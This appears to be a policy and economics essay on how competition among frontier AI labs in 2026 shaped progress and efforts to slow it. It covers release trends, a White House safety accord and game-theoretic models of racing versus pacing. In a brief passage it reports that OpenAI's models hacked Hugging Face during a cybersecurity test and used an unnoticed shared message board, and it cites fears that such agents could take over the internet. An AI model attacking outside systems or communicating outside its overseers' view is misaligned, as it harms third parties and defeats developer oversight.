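Even if the labs did respond to each other, they could not have trained new models in two days. They also had too little time the previous winter, when Google's Gemini 3 set off what S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) calls a "flurry of model announcements". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 seventeen days after that. A rival's launch can persuade a lab to release a finished model earlier or cut short its final tests. This raises the frontier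 a few weeks sooner, but rivalry would have to change the months of research and training before a release to speed up progress for long.

### More releases, smaller steps

The table shows how often the leaders (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) released models and how much the frontier rose, based on Epoch AI's scores from 1 September. The columns for labs near the top count those whose best model was within 7 or 14 ECI points of the record at the end of the period.

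| Period | Labs within 7 points | Labs within 14 points | Leaders' release days | New records after GPT-4 | Points gained | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2024 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 6 | 16.5 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 3 | 8 | 28 | 7 | 12.4 | 1.8 |
| January–August 2026 | 6 | 10 | 19 | 4 | 7.4 | 1.9 |

The leaders had over 50 per cent more release days in 2025 than in 2024, but the frontier gained a quarter fewer points. But calendar years are a crude way to divide up progress. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024, and it alone added six points. If it had come out three weeks later, the frontier would have gained 10.5 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025.

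The size of the improvements is more informative, because some of the later records were tiny. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5, both far less than the margin of error. If we count only records that beat the old one by at least a point, there were five in 2024, five in 2025 and three in the first eight months of 2026. By that count, important advances came no more often than before, even though new models came out more often.

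More frequent releases therefore brought roughly the same progress in smaller steps, at least until August. The steps were larger in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, about 6.5 points above Claude Fable 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. No model between o1 and GPT-6 Astra had beaten the previous record by more than 3.2 points. Including the two autumn models, the frontier gained about 19 points in just over ten months of 2026, in steps averaging about three points.

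The number of labs near the top depends heavily on what the leader has just done. On 11 September 2024, seven labs were within seven points of the record. The next day OpenAI released o1-mini, which raised the record by 6.6 points and left only OpenAI and Anthropic within seven points of it. The pattern in the table, which reverses once the autumn is included, is therefore not good evidence that having more labs near the top slows progress or speeds it up.

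The record score rose by only 0.8 points between late April and the end of August 2026, compared with about five at the usual rate of progress. Meanwhile, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek each improved their best scores by six or seven points. The field looked more crowded at the end of the summer partly because the leaders had barely improved.

Both of these crowded periods ended with large jumps by the leaders. That fits the theory that closely matched rivals push each other hardest. But the same pattern would appear if research advanced in occasional leaps and the followers caught up in between. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

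### What the smaller releases changed

Many of the releases that did not raise the frontier made existing abilities cheaper. Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5 on many tasks at half the cost, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Two months later, Last Week in AI reported that Opus 5.5 was 40 per cent cheaper than Opus 5 and matched Fable 5.1 on most work. By these figures, an ability close to that of Fable 5 became about 70 per cent cheaper within four months of its release.

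Competition probably contributed to this. In August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 per cent, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Fortune (2026) interpreted the cut as a sign that most companies saw little benefit in the extra sophistication of a model like Fable. Even the new record holder was cheaper than the model it replaced. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that writes up to 30 per cent faster than Fable 5.1 and costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

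A small gain on the index can also feel large to users. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that Fable 5 was the biggest improvement he had felt since Claude Opus 4.5. Fable 5 beat the previous record, held by OpenAI, by only 0.8 points, but it scored 4.8 points higher than Anthropic's previous best, which had come out twelve days earlier.

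Fable 5's score may also understate its ability. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and that testers could not readily tell which of the two had answered. On one programming benchmark, the weaker model took over every time.

The opposite is true of Fable 5.2, whose large gain on the index makes little difference in everyday use. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for long, difficult or complex tasks. One such task was a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the model wrote in 30 hours during testing. But it still fell short on some ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's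 own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The leaders on the index do not win on every kind of work either. *DAYJOB*, by the data company Surge AI, reports results on a test of tax work in which a model had to satisfy 95 per cent of the marking criteria to pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, came first, passing 10.8 per cent of attempts. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 passed 5 per cent, both slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 4.8 per cent. Some followers are therefore close to the leaders, or level with them, on particular kinds of work.

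### A faster trend since 2024

Progress sped up at some point in 2024. Epoch AI first estimated that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. That estimate used scores going back to December 2021, the oldest of which are very uncertain. Epoch AI also noted that the METR time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, began to grow about 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

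Epoch AI later tested for a change in the pace of progress on several measures, including a combined mathematics score from different problem sets. Its April 2026 report found evidence of acceleration on the ECI and some of the others. The September 2026 estimate divides models by type instead of by date. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. The best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

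The scale makes steady progress look less dramatic than it is. Epoch AI intends each point to represent an equally impressive gain, but other things we care about may grow much faster than the score. If a five-point gain still corresponds to a doubling of the METR time horizon, a rise of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold every year.

Epoch AI fitted its line to the records up to June 2026 and extended it to the end of the year. The table compares this line with the best score at several dates.

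| Date | Trend | Best score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | 155.0 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | +0.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | 160.1 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | +1.6 |
| 31 August 2026 | 165.2 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | −2.7 |
| 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | +3.7 |
| 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | +6.1 |

At the end of August, the frontier was about ten weeks behind the trend, and three days later it was about three months ahead. This is a good reason to distrust any claim about the pace of progress based on a few months of releases.

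Fable 5.2's score is more unusual. Epoch AI calculated a range that should contain the next record score nine times out of ten if the trend continued. For early November, the top of that range was about 174, right where Fable 5.2 scored. GPT-6.2 Astra reached roughly the same score within days, which makes a fluke in one model's results less likely. But the November scores come from a later fit of the index than the trend does, and scores can shift by a point or so between fits. The trend may have steepened in the autumn, although two models are not enough to establish that.

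### Why the trend does not reveal its cause

The number of labs has grown since 2023, and progress has sped up. Several other things changed over the same years, and each could explain the faster progress even if the number of labs had no effect.

Reasoning is the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, which began around when labs started using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. For several months, the same companies released models with and without reasoning. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while the best model without reasoning scored 135.2. Both faced the same number of competitors, so something else must explain the gap, most likely the new method.

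Reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration. The best score among models without reasoning rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 7.6 points in the next eight months, up to GPT-4.5. Progress in these models seems to have sped up too, perhaps because of larger training runs or stronger competition. But GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, so the early rise could have been much larger than 3.8 points.

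Total computing power has grown throughout. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, because newer chips are better suited to running them. Steady growth in computing power can sustain a steady rise in capability, but it does not easily explain a sudden change in 2024. Computing power may have mattered more once labs had a method that turned extra computation into better answers.

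AI's help with research came after the change in 2024, so it cannot have caused that change, but it could have contributed to the jump in the autumn of 2026. METR estimates that in October, a month before Fable 5.2, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If AI systems now speed up the leaders' research, the frontier would have accelerated even without any new labs since 2024.

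Public scores also depend on when labs release their models. Suppose a lab normally holds a finished model for six months, and competition leads it to cut that to three. At 14 points a year, the shorter wait would add 3.5 points to the public frontier in the year of the change, so measured progress that year would be 17.5 points instead of 14. The following year the rate would return to 14, because the lab's research did not speed up.

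Even the release dates are ambiguous. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but Epoch AI dates its release to 9 July. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after the US government intervened, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. The record stayed in Epoch AI's data, although customers could not use the model that had set it.

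Labs also keep their strongest models to themselves, for reasons ranging from safety tests to a shortage of chips. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" (quoted in The Next Web, *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*). He may have meant models OpenAI already had. If the gap between private and public models changes from year to year, the rate of progress in public models will not match the rate of progress in research.

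Isolating the effect of competition would require a lab to enter or leave the market for reasons unrelated to progress. The withdrawal of Fable 5 came close, since a government decision removed OpenAI's strongest competitor. But OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 within weeks, so it must have planned and trained most of that model while Anthropic was still competing. A competitor would have to be absent for much longer to affect what a rival builds.

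### How the predictions turned out

The 2026 releases give mixed evidence that more labs speed up progress. At the end of August, six labs were within seven points of the record, more than at the end of any previous year, yet the frontier had risen more slowly than the trend. It then rose more than 11 points in ten weeks. Two companies made all of that gain, so it is much stronger evidence that close rivals push each other than that the total number of labs matters. Prices fell quickly throughout, as one would expect with more competitors.

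The slowdown expected from dividing the effort among more labs did not last. Each release improved less on the one before it in 2025 and early 2026, but only because releases came more often. New labs were hiring researchers and renting chips throughout this period, yet the frontier stayed close to its trend and then rose above it. It might have risen even faster with fewer labs, but the releases show no sign of that.

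The 2026 releases best fit the view that a few leading labs set the pace. OpenAI and Anthropic set all six records marked for 2026 in the table of releases. The other labs released models twice as often as before but set no records. Google also set none, although it had the best model in the world in November 2025, so the group of leaders was smaller than a year earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best reason not to dismiss the labs behind the frontier. It never held the record, but Faro told CNBC that it and Fable 5 were the two recent models that had really changed the industry. He described most of the September releases, apart from Astra, as minor updates. A lab that trails the leaders can evidently change what customers expect and what the leaders can charge without advancing the frontier.

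## Does the number of labs decide whether they can slow down together?

The number of labs could also affect the pace of progress by making it easier or harder to agree to slow down. Two companies can negotiate with and watch each other more easily than twenty can. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading labs publicly supported slower progress. Six companies also signed a safety accord, but it put no limit on speed.

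### From the August lull to the White House accord

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic released a major model in August 2026, and the record ECI score had barely moved since April. The companies were probably not holding back, since both launched new flagship models in the first three days of September and must have been preparing them during the lull.

Calls to slow down had begun earlier. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories wanted the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of AI development. Concern grew after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that only then did OpenAI notice that models it had been training for months had access to what was in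 effect a shared message board.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet.

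Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps, each involving more parties than the last. First, a single lab can give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Agreements between rivals to hold back their products can raise problems under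 competition law, even if only two companies are involved.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

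*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring the outside auditors and January dates for control standards and board reviews. So having six companies did not prevent an agreement on audits. But a lab sacrifices much less by accepting audits than by giving up a lead, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released models in September at about three times their earlier rate.

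### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposal

The clearest case of a lab slowing itself down became public on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. In his announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

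Six weeks of progress at the usual rate adds about 1.6 points on the ECI. In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize drops from 33 to 31 per cent if it falls six weeks behind two equal rivals. The real loss could be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving models it has already pre-trained. But one reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could slow it down for longer than six weeks.

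OpenAI's phased launch of GPT-6 Astra in September was a different kind of delay because it kept a finished model from most customers for a time. That slows the spread of the technology but doesn't necessarily slow research.

Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Lotz (2026) reported it the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei also proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier development more generally. He still opposes a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

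Amodei also describes a problem with relying on one careful lab. Anthropic hopes that its good practices will spread through competition for staff and customers, and he thinks this works best when Anthropic leads, but he accepts that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

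OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and to prove their safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In a commentary with the same title as the proposal, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

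A shared limit also needs a measure that every lab accepts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

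### When two rivals can hold each other back

Economists usually expect a voluntary agreement like this to collapse, because each company gains by breaking it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without a government making them.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

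A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. If both race, both profits grow at α − β. If both advance only as fast as the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at g(α − β) without any danger. Suppose the danger above the threshold is a constant rate λ, and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. For firms that start level at the threshold, each unit of current profit is then worth

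pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing if λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing. If λ is lower, neither firm would keep to a slower pace, because it could do better by racing, whatever its rival did.

Racing is no longer stable when the danger exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. This is the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing to the threshold's pace, so above this cutoff the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, either outcome can last.

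The table applies these formulas with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. The units are arbitrary. The last column shows how long a firm could hide its progress before pacing broke down.

| Danger while racing (λ) | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can last if progress is visible | Longest hidden period that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only | None |
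| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Either | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | Either | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only | Any |

At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be 16 per cent better off pacing than racing, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same racing value in which a leader slows down but its rival does not. The leader gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would have had by racing from the start. So each firm will slow down only if it expects the other to do the same. Public statements like those of September could help create that expectation, but a lab can make a statement without changing its plans.

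Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less by matching its speed. If the threshold rose at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, safety takes too long to catch up and the firms prefer to race. So the longer the labs put off an agreement, the harder it may be to reach.

### Why hidden progress matters

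In the analysis so far, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Real labs use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys the model, which is when its rival finds out.

Pacing then depends on each firm's threat to race forever once it detects that its rival has exceeded the safe speed. A firm that cheats can race unnoticed throughout the detection delay and build a lead that its rival never closes, because both then move at full speed. If the delay is long enough, that lead is worth more than continued cooperation. At a danger of 0.6 in the table, pacing lasts only if the delay is very short, while at 0.9 the delay can be about seven times as long. Whatever the delay, two firms may still race if each expects the other to.

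Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators such as METR. These evaluators would help only if rivals learned what they found. As Gan points out, the White House accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. An auditor could tell Anthropic's board that its models were safe without OpenAI learning how quickly those models were improving.

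### A third or a tenth lab

Fudenberg and Koh prove their results only for two firms, but the number of labs need not matter much if the labs are all alike. If profits depended on a firm's own capability and its rivals' average capability, the same calculation would give the same cutoffs for ten identical firms. If each new rival further reduced everyone's profits, racing together would be worth less and pacing would be easier.

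Real labs differ in how dangerous they think AI is, how patient their investors are and how much they can hide. One unwilling lab at the frontier can be enough to restart the race. If each lab independently has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to slow down, the chance that all of them are willing is 81 per cent with two labs, 73 per cent with three and 35 per cent with ten.

A lab far behind the frontier is less of a problem for a joint slowdown. In the model, danger depends only on the most advanced firm. The pacing strategy lets a follower race until it catches up, while a leader that is close enough to the safety threshold waits for it. Thinking Machines could therefore keep going at full speed without breaking the agreement. But a slowdown among the leaders gives other labs time to reach the frontier, so an agreement between two companies may soon need to include five or six.

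### One lab's restraint and a common rule

If no agreement is possible, a cautious lab can still slow down alone. Gan calculates the effect in the three-lab model described earlier, where racing labs each put half their computing power into research and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The table compares one lab's restraint with a rule that holds all three labs to the same research share.

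| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Probability under a common rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even a lab that almost stops its research achieves only about a quarter of the benefit of the common rule. Most of that benefit comes from the lab itself creating less danger. The probability would have fallen from 75 to about 61 per cent even if its two rivals had carried on as before, and their partial slowdown lowers it further to 57 per cent.

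One lab's restraint reduces the risk less when there are more labs. If ten labs shared the same total danger equally and one stopped while the other nine carried on at the same rate, the probability of disaster would fall only from 75 to 71 per cent. With two labs, one stopping would reduce it from 75 to 51 per cent.

The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows down slightly. Each rival's chance of winning the commercial prize rises, so it has less left to gain from hurrying, but the prize also becomes a larger part of what it expects to own. Gan shows that rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times what a lab is worth without it, with four more than 8 times,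 and with five more than 15 times.

The 6 per cent in the table depends on labs accepting a takeoff period of 69 months instead of 18. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best such rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe only to 47 per cent. A common rule also achieves less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

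Gan also applies the model to the White House accord and finds that the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But the labs would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4 per cent.

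If the audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would again race faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. These calculations cannot test how well the audits work, since an auditor might catch a dangerous model that its developer missed.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find that one sometimes can. The results differ mainly because Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole period and cannot punish a rival that breaks its word, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Whether a real pledge could last therefore depends heavily on how soon labs would notice a breach, and quick detection is easier to arrange among three labs than among ten.

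### Labs outside an agreement

An agreement among American labs would not bind their Chinese competitors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China refused, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

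Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If American labs cut their pace in half and Chinese labs kept theirs, the Chinese labs would catch up in about 14 months. They might take longer, because followers seem to get much of their progress from copying, and a slower leader gives them less to copy. After that, further American restraint would slow the frontier only if the Chinese labs slowed down too, however few American labs there were.

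Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, two governments could restrain each other under the same conditions as two companies, provided each could see what the other's labs were doing. Amodei lists verifying compliance as one challenge of a global agreement.

Open-weight models also make a joint slowdown harder, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. These models are only months behind the best ones, so an agreement that exempted their developers would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months at most, unless slowing the frontier labs also slowed the open-weight developers.

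### Binding many labs by law

Fewer labs would make an agreement easier to negotiate and monitor, but would also give the remaining labs more power. Forethought prefers several Western projects to one for this reason. OpenAI, in its proposal for shared limits, also credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". A small group of companies that controls the best models could also use safety rules to keep newcomers out, as critics of Amodei's plan fear.

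Competition law could obstruct even a safety agreement. The signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. American guidance on standard-setting calls for weighing the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. Gan's model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

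A government can avoid much of this problem by imposing the limit itself, and a law can cover any number of companies. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to every developer that crosses it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, which far outnumber frontier AI labs. More labs would mean more evaluators and more chances to miss a breach, but the labs would not all have to trust each other.

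The number of labs still affects how strict such a law must be. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a limit on the risk from each company. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would enforce the limit. One of its examples is a limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month. If every lab reached this limit, the total risk over a year would be about 11 per cent with one lab, 30 per cent with three and 70 per cent with ten. To keep the total risk constant, the government would have to lower every lab's limit each time another lab reached the frontier.
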